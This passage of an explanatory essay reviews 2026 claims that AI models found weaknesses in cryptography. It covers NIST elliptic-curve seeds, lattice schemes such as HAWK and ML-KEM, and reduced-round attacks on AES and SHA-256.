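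Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds were "just timestamps". More exactly, they came from a standard random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026) says an internal Claude model worked this out in under thirty minutes.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, rewrote the procedure and got the published seeds. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the NSA could have chosen among only about a billion (2^30) seeds, even if it had been free to pick any moment in 1997 or 1998. The most specific backdoor theory requires a choice among about 2^70. About half the valid seeds that the procedure generates are missing from the published list for unknown reasons, but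 his estimate allows generously for this.

The discovery did not weaken any encryption. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, added that it did not make language models a threat to encryption, because the search was largely brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to try. The discovery makes it implausible that the NSA picked out rare weak curves, but it is not evidence against a weakness that all curves of that size share, since nobody would have needed to pick a seed to exploit one.

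A result about curves in general followed later in October. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a preprint by Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum. The preprint gives a classical algorithm for discrete logarithms on curves over b-bit primes, with an expected running time of 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))), where the O stands for an unspecified constant. The work builds on the refutation that month of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems.

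The new algorithm is subexponential, like the number field sieve, but only just. The exponent in the sieve's formula grows roughly as the cube root of the key length, while the new algorithm's exponent grows as the key length divided by a factor that barely increases. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a 256-bit curve would take about 2^152 steps, more than the 2^128 of Pollard's method, and the new algorithm would be faster only above 65,536 bits. If the constant were 2, it would be faster only for keys longer than 2^256 bits, which are too long to write down. The preprint gives no figure for P-256, the standard 256-bit NIST curve, so it shows no advantage at any size in use.

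A preprint by Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren followed on 24 November, and people on social media claimed that elliptic-curve signatures had been broken. The preprint's algorithm makes no random choices, unlike the one from Bochum and another by Kaarelson, but it assumes a construction from OpenAI's work on the hypothesis. Satoru Kanno (菅野 哲), chief technology officer of the Japanese firm GMO Connect, read the preprint in full for his article *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"). He calculated that, against P-256, a single stage of the algorithm would take far more computation than Pollard's whole attack. He found no reason to change the estimate of about 128 bits of security, though he would not rule out a faster version.

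The news in early December was more serious for elliptic curves. The NSA warned of "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, but that "cracked" is the wrong word as far as outsiders know. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, reports that the findings concern elliptic curves and do not affect RSA. If so, Marlinspike's confidence in factoring has held up so far, and the weakness is in the less familiar problem.

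The size of the weakness remains unconfirmed. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that an N-bit curve now gives N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. A 256-bit curve would drop from 128 bits to 85, making an attack about seven trillion times faster. Cook estimates that the energy to break one key would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. A government could pay that to read something it badly wanted, but not to read everyone's traffic.

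On these figures the rumoured attack would be far more dangerous than the Bochum algorithm, even though its running time is still fully exponential and theorists would rank it lower. Longer keys would also work against it, since a 384-bit curve would provide the 128 bits of security expected from a 256-bit one. The NSA advises users who cannot yet switch to post-quantum schemes to choose the strongest options on its 2015 list, which had already dropped P-256 and kept the 384-bit curve. This advice is consistent with such an attack, but would be odd if the agency feared a polynomial-time one. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015 and that AI has only rediscovered it. The 2015 list is suggestive, but the NSA would have made the same choice if it had simply wanted a larger safety margin for top-secret data.

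## How exposed is lattice-based cryptography?

NIST's main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves are lattice schemes, which Schneier ranked as the public-key targets most vulnerable to new mathematics. These schemes vary a great deal in how much extra structure they have, though Cook treats them as a single group. The most important attacks of 2026 worked only where that structure was present.

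### Equations that are slightly wrong

Most lattice schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to solve a set of equations whose right-hand sides each contain a small error.

Suppose the secret is a = 4 and b = 7, and that all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. Two correct equations about the secret are

3a + 5b = 13

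2a + 6b = 16

because 47 leaves a remainder of 13 and 50 leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can solve these by the elimination method taught in school. Now add 1 to the first answer and subtract 1 from the second, so that the equations end in 14 and 15. Elimination then gives a = 16 and b = 0, which is nowhere near the secret. The method works by multiplying equations and subtracting one from another, and it multiplies the errors too.

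With two unknowns, an attacker could try all 289 pairs and keep the one that nearly fits every equation. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, has 512 unknowns. Each has only seven possible values, but together they allow about 2^1437 combinations.

The possible sets of error-free answers, along with every set made by adding multiples of 17 to those answers, form a regular grid of points called a lattice. The published answers are a point slightly off the grid, and finding the nearest grid point reveals the secret. The methods that find short vectors in a lattice can also find this point, but for the sizes and errors that designers choose, their running time grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

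To receive messages, the owner of the secret publishes many slightly wrong equations. A sender adds a few of them together. Adding the two above gives 5a + 11b = 12, since 14 + 15 is 29. The two errors cancel here, but usually a small one is left over. To send a 0, the sender passes the new equation on unchanged. To send a 1, the sender first adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side, which becomes 3. The owner knows the true value is 12, so a right-hand side at or near 12 means 0 and one far from it means 1. Nobody else can tell a slightly wrong equation from a badly wrong one. ML-KEM uses a more elaborate version of the same idea.

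### What the extra structure is for

Plain learning with errors is bulky. For example, 512 equations in 512 unknowns have 262,144 random coefficients. Designers save space and time by choosing only some of the coefficients at random and deriving the rest by a rule.

In the ring version, only the first row is random. Each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. If the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, the second is −4, 1, 2, 3 and the third is −3, −4, 1, 2. Multiplying by this matrix is the same as multiplying polynomials and replacing x^n with −1, which computers can do very quickly. Here n is the degree of the ring, and when n is a power of two, mathematicians call the ring a power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

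The module version is a compromise that arranges several of these blocks in a small grid and chooses each one independently. The secret fills k blocks, and k is called the rank. ML-KEM-512 has a two-by-two grid of blocks with n = 256, so it needs 1,024 random coefficients instead of 262,144. Larger versions of ML-KEM use more blocks of the same size.

| Version | Degree n | Rank k | Unknowns, n × k | Meant to match |
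|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 256 | 2 | 512 | AES-128 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 256 | 3 | 768 | AES-192 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | AES-256 |

ML-DSA, NIST's lattice standard for signatures, also keeps n at 256. The digits in the names ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 give the dimensions of its grids, from four by four to eight by seven.

An ML-KEM-512 public key takes 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses plain learning with errors, needs 9,616. Compact keys helped ML-KEM spread quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists most web browsers and servers, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among its users.

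Attackers know the shifting rule as well as designers do, but until recently it seemed to help them little. As Ryan explains, the most practical attacks don't use the structure and treat a structured lattice as if it were a random one of the same size. ML-KEM's designers estimated its security the same way.

### Warnings about the structure

Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed one of the most widely used elliptic curves, argued in June 2026 that this was too optimistic. His post *Understanding lattice risks*, on the cr.yp.to blog, answers someone who wanted to use ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve scheme alongside it. That person had argued that no known attack exploited module structure of rank 2 or more to outperform general lattice methods.

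Bernstein replied with the history of rank-1 module lattices, also called ideal lattices. Craig Gentry's celebrated 2009 scheme for computing on encrypted data relied on them. With the usual choice of ring, a quantum computer could break that scheme in polynomial time. Bernstein pointed out weaknesses in the underlying problems in 2014, others took the ideas much further, and Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song published the details of the attack in 2025.

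The ring version of learning with errors was not broken when Gentry's scheme was, but it lost some of its theoretical support. A well-known 2012 proof of its security assumes that ideal-lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and Bernstein says no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption. The designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, cited the progress against rank 1 when they chose higher ranks in 2017. Bernstein asked whether the barrier between rank 1 and higher ranks would hold or would fail like earlier supposed barriers.

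He also cited a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits in attacks on ML-KEM by using its module structure. Saving three bits, for example, would make an attack eight times faster. That would not help an attacker in practice, but it would mean that the claim he was answering was already false.

Attacks on plain lattices have improved too. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a scheme with 256-dimensional lattices would take about 2^150 operations. Many later papers each cut a few bits from that estimate, so FrodoKEM's designers, who started from the 2010 scheme, had to use much larger dimensions. Proofs of the kind Ajtai pioneered don't settle how secure these schemes are either. In 2023, Joel Gärtner worked hard to minimize the dimension at which such a proof would cover plain learning with errors. He could not get it down to 10,000, and ML-KEM's largest version has dimension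 only 1,024.

Bernstein is not neutral, because he helped design NTRU Prime, a lattice scheme that avoids this kind of ring, and NIST chose Kyber over it. Also, no one can infer from past failures how likely the next one is. But his question about rank was a good one, and Anthropic published a partial answer within five months.

### HAWK

The first serious AI-found attack on a lattice scheme was against HAWK, a signature scheme. HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which has little to do with noisy equations. Its public key describes a rotated copy of a very simple lattice, and the private key amounts to the rotation. In two dimensions, recovering the private key would be like finding the angle of a tilted sheet of graph paper, which is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions.

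HAWK is fast and compact partly because it uses a rank-2 module instead of an unstructured lattice. Researchers were already looking for weaknesses in that choice. Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, describe a 2024 attack that solves the type of problem HAWK relies on in polynomial time, but only in number systems that cryptographers do not use.

HAWK had survived two years and two rounds of expert review in NIST's search for additional signature schemes when Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for access to the model. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly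 gave advice about managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

They had found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Mathematicians had already proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not determined whether an efficient way existed for HAWK. The attack needs no quantum computer. The table gives the estimated computation needed to recover a private key.

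| Version | Earlier estimate | With the new attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 times |

Anthropic described this as cutting the strength of HAWK's keys in half. The exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%, but that did about as much damage to the design as halving them would have. HAWK-512 was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES-128, and 2^108 is about a million times smaller than 2^128. The next size up would restore the margin, but HAWK's appeal was its small keys and signatures, and its designers withdrew it.

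Nobody could have forged signatures with the full-size versions of HAWK. The attacker imagined earlier, who could run 2^80 steps, would need about 270 million times as many to recover one HAWK-512 key. HAWK failed because it missed its security target, and competitions are meant to expose such failures before anyone depends on a scheme.

Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect lattice cryptography in general. HAWK's public key is a copy of one particular lattice disguised by a rotation, and the lattice's symmetry helps an attacker recover that rotation. The public keys of ML-KEM and ML-DSA are noisy equations with random coefficients. They contain no hidden rotation, so knowing the symmetries of HAWK's lattice does not help remove the noise.

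An August project also found flaws in schemes outside the standards. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents generated many possible attacks on published schemes, tested them exactly and passed the survivors to a human reviewer. Eight constructions, several of them lattice-based, failed to do what their designers had claimed. One of them, a voting protocol, failed to hide how a coerced voter had voted. In every case the fault was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem, not in the problem itself. HAWK's weakness was more fundamental because it made the scheme's own lattice problem easier.

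### The quantum algorithm for module lattices

Anthropic's next lattice results concerned the family of problems that the standards use. It published four papers on 30 November, two weeks after showing them to outside cryptographers and the US government. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the results. The papers came with proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that a checked theorem does not necessarily correspond to every claim in the accompanying paper.

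The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices over power-of-two rings, including some versions of learning with errors. For a fixed rank, CIRG gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where the O stands for an unspecified constant. Until autumn 2026, the best known attacks on such lattices took exponential time, even on quantum computers, and the classical attacks published since are only slightly faster.

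If a designer doubles n from 256 to 512 and leaves the rank alone, the work required for an exponential attack rises from, say, 2^100 to 2^200. With the new algorithm, the exponent grows in proportion to (log2 n)^2, which rises by only 27%, from 64 to 81. A designer who relied on larger blocks for extra security would gain much less than expected. The improvement comes from the ring structure, so the algorithm does not apply to random lattices.

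The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add blocks instead of enlarging them. This makes the algorithm less effective against them, because its exponent also contains a power of the rank, k. If that power were k itself, moving from rank 2 to rank 4 would double the exponent.

At n = 256, n^(log2 n) is 256^8, or 2^64, which would be an alarmingly low number of operations for an attack. The real number is vastly higher because the formula leaves out constants and lower-order factors, which are enormous here. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations, even after allowing for improvements its members made with the help of AI models and for assumptions that favour the attacker.

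The required hardware is just as remote. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, estimated that the new algorithms would need at least billions of logical qubits. Estimates for breaking RSA-3072 or a 256-bit elliptic curve are around two thousand. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) adds that the attacks would run for longer than the life of the galaxy. Anyone who could build a large quantum computer would therefore find the older schemes much easier to break than their replacements.

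FN-DSA, a third lattice signature scheme that NIST is preparing to standardize, fits this explanation less well because the larger of its two versions raises the degree n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan considers all three schemes potentially affected and thinks cryptographers should reassess their strength in light of the new results. But even 1,024 is far smaller than the degrees at which he expects the algorithm to help, and he advises people who already use these schemes to do nothing for now.

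Outside experts mostly saw the result as important mathematics with no immediate consequences. Constantin (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi called Anthropic's result "very significant" and that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT does not expect it to threaten today's encryption.

### What Anthropic did not find

Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for building cryptography on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all of this meaningful evidence that the main unstructured schemes would withstand quantum computers.

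A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence of security if the search was thorough. CIRG has asked AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly anyone searched for attacks on plain lattices. The three supporting papers are better evidence because other people can check them.

After these results, structured lattices look weaker than before and unstructured lattices look slightly stronger. Otto reports that Anthropic became somewhat less confident about the long-term prospects of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but still ranks both among the strongest public-key schemes available.

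It is hard to predict whether the improvements that CIRG expects will make the standards easier to break, and advances on other problems have had mixed practical results. The quasi-polynomial algorithms for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic soon proved useful in practice. The quantum attack on ideal lattices has existed in some form for years but has not led to a practical attack on the ring version of learning with errors.

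The threat depends largely on why the attack needs so much computation at n = 256. If most of it comes from inefficiency in a first attempt, others may remove it quickly, as often happens once a new method is public. If the method can't work without it, the result may stay theoretical. Even a huge improvement might not be enough, since reducing 2^1000 operations to the square root of that number would still leave 2^500, far more than existing attacks on ML-KEM-512 need. An attacker would also need a quantum computer much larger than any that exists.

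### Other claims against lattices

A few classical results from the autumn also describe attacks that are faster in theory. One group follows from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as does the elliptic-curve algorithm from Bochum. An example is *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from Nigel Smart, who had helped to identify weak elliptic curves in the 1990s. It assumes a theorem from the earlier preprints, and its main case has secrets made only of zeros and ones. Its attack might overtake ordinary ones only at astronomical problem sizes, and Smart explicitly claims no practical attack.

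In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (2026), Honggang Hu proved that a classical algorithm solves plain learning with errors (LWE) in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for some choices of modulus and error size, where Θ hides constants. But ln ln n grows very slowly, reaching 2 when n is about 1,600 and 3 only when n is above 500 million. The analysis assumes that the coefficients are all independent, so it does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

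A much more serious claim circulated for about two weeks in August. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) announced a fast quantum solution to a problem that Regev had linked to lattices two decades earlier. The claim had to be taken seriously because Daniel Simon's work in the 1990s led directly to Shor's algorithm. A correct result would have most directly weakened plain learning with errors, the basis of FrodoKEM, the cautious choice.

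By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had refuted the claim. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), they proved that the algorithm itself cannot work, so repairing Simon's proof would not help. Bernstein (2026) noted that a computer had checked their proof, and that it shows each success takes at least 2^(n/9) work, which is exponential. Simon added a reply to his paper in October and revised the draft, but the refutation stands.

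Something similar had happened in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Within days, two researchers independently found a bug that Chen could not fix, which invalidated the claim. In his blog post *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), Schneier said the announcement had not surprised him, because nobody had analysed lattice schemes enough to be confident in them.

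Both failures are slight evidence that lattice-based cryptography is secure, since capable people tried hard to break it and did not succeed. They also show how quickly specialists can now check a dramatic claim. Unlike the two failed attempts, Anthropic's algorithm had computer-checked proofs from the start and is not presented as practical.

### Cook's sentence about lattices

The attack on HAWK, a highly structured lattice scheme, is the clearest evidence for Cook's doubt that lattice schemes are immune to new mathematics. It uses new mathematics to weaken HAWK and runs on ordinary computers. The attack had been public for four months when Cook posted his essay, so he could have cited it.

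The November algorithm supports Cook's doubt in a way he had not described. He treated quantum computers and new mathematics as separate threats, and this was new mathematics for a quantum computer. It therefore also bears on the general belief he reported, that lattice schemes are immune to quantum computers. For module lattices, that belief now needs more careful wording, such as that no known quantum attack comes anywhere near breaking the sizes in use.

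Cook's phrase "mathematical structure" is too broad for lattices. All lattices have some structure, but the new algorithm exploits the ring structure in ML-KEM, an optional feature that designers added for speed and small keys. The same set of papers made plain lattices, which lack this ring structure, look safer. Reading Cook's sentence as an equal warning about every lattice scheme would miss this important distinction.

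Events so far have not followed Schneier's order either. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they were withholding, which reportedly concern elliptic curves, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. If both reports are right, the older elliptic curves were the first widely used public-key schemes to lose real security to mathematics found by AI, while the lattice standards lost only some of the theoretical confidence behind them.

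## How safe are AES and SHA-256?

A serious weakness in AES or SHA-256 would do great harm even if every public-key scheme remained secure. Cook thought such a weakness unlikely because both designs rely far more on scrambling data than on mathematics.

### What the muddle consists of

AES works on 16 bytes at a time, arranged in a four-by-four square. It combines the square with 16 bytes of key material, then puts the result through 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key or 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round replaces every byte according to a fixed table called the S-box, in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 99, 124, 119 and 123. It then shifts the rows sideways by different amounts, blends the four bytes in each column, and adds more key material. The last round skips the blending.

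If one byte of the message changes, four bytes differ after the first round and all sixteen after the second. The later rounds keep scrambling data that is already well mixed. The S-box is the only nonlinear step on the path from message to output. Without it, AES would be as weak as the purely additive cipher imagined earlier.

SHA-256 cuts a message into 64-byte blocks and pads the last one. It keeps a running state of eight 32-bit numbers. Each block changes this state in 64 steps of adding, rotating and combining bits. After the 64th step, the function adds back the state it had before the block, so nobody can simply run the steps in reverse. The state after the last block is the hash, which is 32 bytes long even for a one-gigabyte file of about 16 million blocks.

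Much of this muddle comes from switching between two kinds of addition. Ordinary addition carries, so adding 1 to 7 turns binary 0111 into 1000 and changes all four bits. XOR adds bits without carrying, so the same two numbers give 0110 and only one bit changes. Equations that are simple for one operation become messy when the other is mixed in. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) makes this point about BLAKE3, a newer hash function he helped design. He says it can only be described as a long list of such operations, which leaves an attacker nothing simpler to study.

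AES is less purely muddled, because its S-box, a substitution table that looks arbitrary, follows a formula. The formula treats each byte as an element of a finite field with 256 elements, takes the reciprocal, and then mixes the bits in a fixed way. The designers chose reciprocals because they could prove that the table resisted two standard kinds of statistical attack. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk argued that the resulting equations might be simple enough to break the full cipher, but later analysis showed that their method would not work as they had hoped.

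Some hash functions are mostly mathematics, so Cook's category is less uniform than it sounds. Aumasson's examples include VSH, which uses operations like RSA's. This structure made it possible to prove that collisions are hard to find, but VSH turned out to be weak against attempts to reverse it.

### What a quantum computer would gain

Shor's algorithm works against RSA and elliptic curves because it can find a repeating pattern in them. Nobody knows of a similarly useful pattern in AES, so a quantum attacker would have to use Lov Grover's 1996 search method, which finds one right answer among N possibilities in about √N steps. For AES-128, that means about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128.

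That is fewer than the 2^80 steps the well-funded attacker imagined earlier could run, but Grover's steps have to follow one another, so adding machines helps much less. A million machines finish an ordinary key search a million times sooner, while a million quantum computers running Grover's algorithm finish only about a thousand times sooner. A quantum computer that tested a key every microsecond, which would be very fast for an error-corrected machine, would need about half a million years. A million such machines would still need about five hundred years.

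A longer key removes even this concern. A quantum search would need 2^128 steps to break AES-256, which takes only about 40% more computing to use than AES-128 because it has 14 rounds instead of 10. Theorists proved in the 1990s that no quantum method that only tests candidates can do fundamentally better than √N, so a faster quantum attack would have to exploit the internal structure of AES.

Reversing SHA-256 with Grover's search would also take about 2^128 steps. 南 (2026), in *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, reports an estimate from a regional technology chief at the security company Tenable. By that estimate, a quantum computer running a trillion searches a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file with a given SHA-256 value.

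Collisions, which are pairs of inputs with the same hash, are easier to find, even without a quantum computer. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although it is unlikely that anyone shares yours. For the same reason, an attacker who can use any colliding pair needs only about 2^128 hashes to find one in SHA-256. In theory, a quantum algorithm lowers this to about 2^85, but it needs a quantum-readable memory of similar size, which could easily require more resources than the algorithm saves.

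### Seven rounds out of ten

On 28 July 2026, the day it announced the HAWK attack, Anthropic published an attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. Cryptographers routinely attack shortened ciphers because they can usually measure nothing useful by attacking a good cipher at full length. With shortened versions, they can see how quickly the difficulty rises with each added round and which techniques might one day work against more rounds.

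The work needed to attack AES rises very steeply with the number of rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best earlier attacks on five, six and seven rounds. For all ten rounds, it relies on a 2011 attack that is only about four times faster than trying every key.

| Rounds of AES-128 | Steps in the best attack before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 2^16 |
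| 6 | about 2^40 |
| 7 | about 2^99 |
| 10 (the full cipher) | about 2^126 |

A desktop computer could run 2^40 steps in under an hour, but nobody could run 2^99. Anthropic's attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on the measure, which reduces the number of steps to roughly 2^90.

The attacker must also choose about 2^105 blocks of data and get the victim to encrypt them all with the same key. A device that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would need more than a trillion years. In a mailing-list reply, cryptographer Jon Callas called the attack a real result but no big deal, because that much data is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum". He also points out that studying reduced rounds is normal (Callas, 2026, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*).

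The attack does not extend to the full cipher, which has three more rounds. Cryptographers first attacked seven rounds in 2000. Since then, nobody has published an attack on eight or more rounds of AES-128 that does much better than trying every key.

Matthew Green found the result much less interesting than the one on HAWK and described it as a modest improvement on work from 2013. He was unsure how real the speed-up was, because it might shrink once someone worked out every detail.

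Claude had the idea for the attack within about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes their tests. They ran the whole attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but only by skipping the two parts that are too big to run. These tests are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it is exactly as fast as the paper calculates.

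In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini trace the attack's improvement to the formula behind the S-box table. This is the most interesting part of the attack for Cook's argument, and it fits Cassels's remark well, since the attackers gained from mathematics that the designers had put into a mostly muddled cipher. But the improvement was only a factor of a few hundred, while the HAWK attack left HAWK-512 at least a million times weaker than its 128-bit target.

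Aumasson thinks it may matter more that the model found no stronger attack, let alone one on all ten rounds. This is mildly reassuring, but the project cost only about $100,000, and a government could spend far more attacking the world's most widely used cipher.

### Muddled designs that failed

Hash functions that rely on scrambling data can be broken without elegant mathematics, as MD5 and SHA-1 were. Both belong to the same family as SHA-256 and use similar operations. MD5, published in 1992, has a 128-bit output, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^64 hashes. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found one in 2004, and a laptop can now do it in seconds. For SHA-1, which dates from 1995, a collision should have taken about 2^80 hashes. Wang's team showed in 2005 that an attacker needed far fewer, and researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found a collision in 2017 with about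 2^63.

In 2008 researchers used an MD5 collision to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used another to disguise itself as a Microsoft update.

Cryptographers did not break MD5 or SHA-1 by proving a theorem. Aumasson says the SHA-1 attacks relied on certain small differences between inputs surviving the scrambling unusually often. Cryptographers frequently find such biases by experiment, without knowing why they exist. So Cook can correctly say that these attacks were not the "mathematical breakthroughs" he had in mind. But such attacks can still harm people, as one on MD5 did when it was used to spread the Flame malware.

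MD5 and SHA-1 failed slowly and only partially. Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in MD5 eight years before the first full collision, and users of SHA-1 had twelve years' warning. Nobody has found a practical way to recover an arbitrary input from either function's output. SHA-256 has a more complicated design and has held up much better. In 2024 researchers produced a collision for a version with 31 of its 64 steps.

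### What AI has broken since

Aumasson is confident that language models won't break any established symmetric scheme. He argues that nearly all attacks on such schemes track how differences between inputs spread, and that people have already explored this approach thoroughly. He also thinks finding attacks is harder for a model because it requires designing, running and interpreting experiments. His second argument is weaker because Claude spent days running experiments on AES, and models now seem quite good at that kind of work.

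Anthropic's July announcement included several early results on other ciphers. LEA, a lightweight cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed about 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in about an hour on a desktop. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the runner-up to AES in NIST's competition. It improved attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon, and on the stream cipher Salsa20, by less than tenfold.

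Full-strength breaks were rarer. Fluri and colleagues gave five AI models 191 schemes to attack, most of them old entries in NIST competitions. Of these, 142 had no known attack quick enough to run in the tests. The models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength, ten because of programming errors, two because of gaps in the specifications, and only two because of real flaws in the design. One of the two flawed designs, SpoC, was symmetric. Two models independently recovered its 128-bit key by exploiting a flaw in how SpoC used its scrambling function, but they did not break the function itself.

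In July, the strongest model in the benchmark broke only weakened versions of Waterfall, and models beat Blender only through errors in its code. By November, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had reported that an internal model found collisions in the full versions of Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, two hash functions from the competition that produced SHA-3. Finding each collision took at most a few seconds on a single processor core.

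Nobody depends on either function, and both had received far less scrutiny than SHA-256. But they are muddled designs that survived on paper for well over a decade before an AI model broke them outright. They differ from SHA-256 in the quality of the muddle rather than the ratio of muddle to mathematics, and outsiders can judge that quality only by how many capable people have attacked a design and failed.

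### Adding more muddle

In July, Green compared designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it in cement. He doubted that many more hours of machine intelligence would untangle such a cipher, but by October he had become pessimistic about symmetric ciphers too. Schneier has a stronger reason for optimism, which is that designers can always make a cipher harder to untangle.

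In a 2018 essay that he quoted again in November, Schneier imagined an AES variant with 128 rounds and a 512-bit block and key. He wrote that it would be secure until computers are made of "something other than matter", unless mathematics is very different from what we think. Running roughly nine times as many rounds as AES-256 would be a nuisance for a busy server, but most people would never notice it when sending a message. Public-key designers have no similarly easy fix, because a larger RSA key does little against Shor's algorithm.

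Existing ciphers differ a lot in how many spare rounds they have. Fluri and colleagues list attacks on 7 of the 20 rounds of ChaCha, which many websites use instead of AES. The attacks they list reach 7 of 10 rounds for AES-128 and 29 of 31 for Present, a small cipher with an international standard. All of these attacks need too much computation to run. Aumasson argued in 2019 that most ciphers have more rounds than they need and that nine would be enough for AES-128. He does not expect AI to prove him wrong, but a cipher with fewer spare rounds would depend more on that forecast.

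A longer key doesn't improve every part of a design. Callas notes that critics considered the 192-bit and 256-bit versions of AES a bit weak when NIST selected the cipher. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published an attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256 that takes about 2^99.5 steps. It works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys whose relationship the attacker has chosen, which well-designed software does not allow.

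Extra rounds take little computation but are slow to deploy, because chip makers build AES directly into processors. Fluri and colleagues warn that replacing a standard in hardware and firmware takes years. Schneier's cipher is also only a thought experiment, with no standard or tested software. The world is better prepared to replace SHA-256. NIST standardized SHA-3 in 2015, and its internal design is so different from SHA-256's that an attack on one would probably not work on the other.

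## Does an attack need a kind of idea that AI has not produced?

Cook doubts the rumours because, he argues, proving a widely believed theorem breaks no encryption, and an attack takes more creativity than settling conjectures does. The AI results of 2026 support the first claim far better than the second.

### What the Riemann hypothesis is about

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that, near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes, which is 130 too many.

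The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x does not grow much faster than the square root of x. When x is one million, the hypothesis allows an error of about 550, and plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* puts the actual error at 24% of that.

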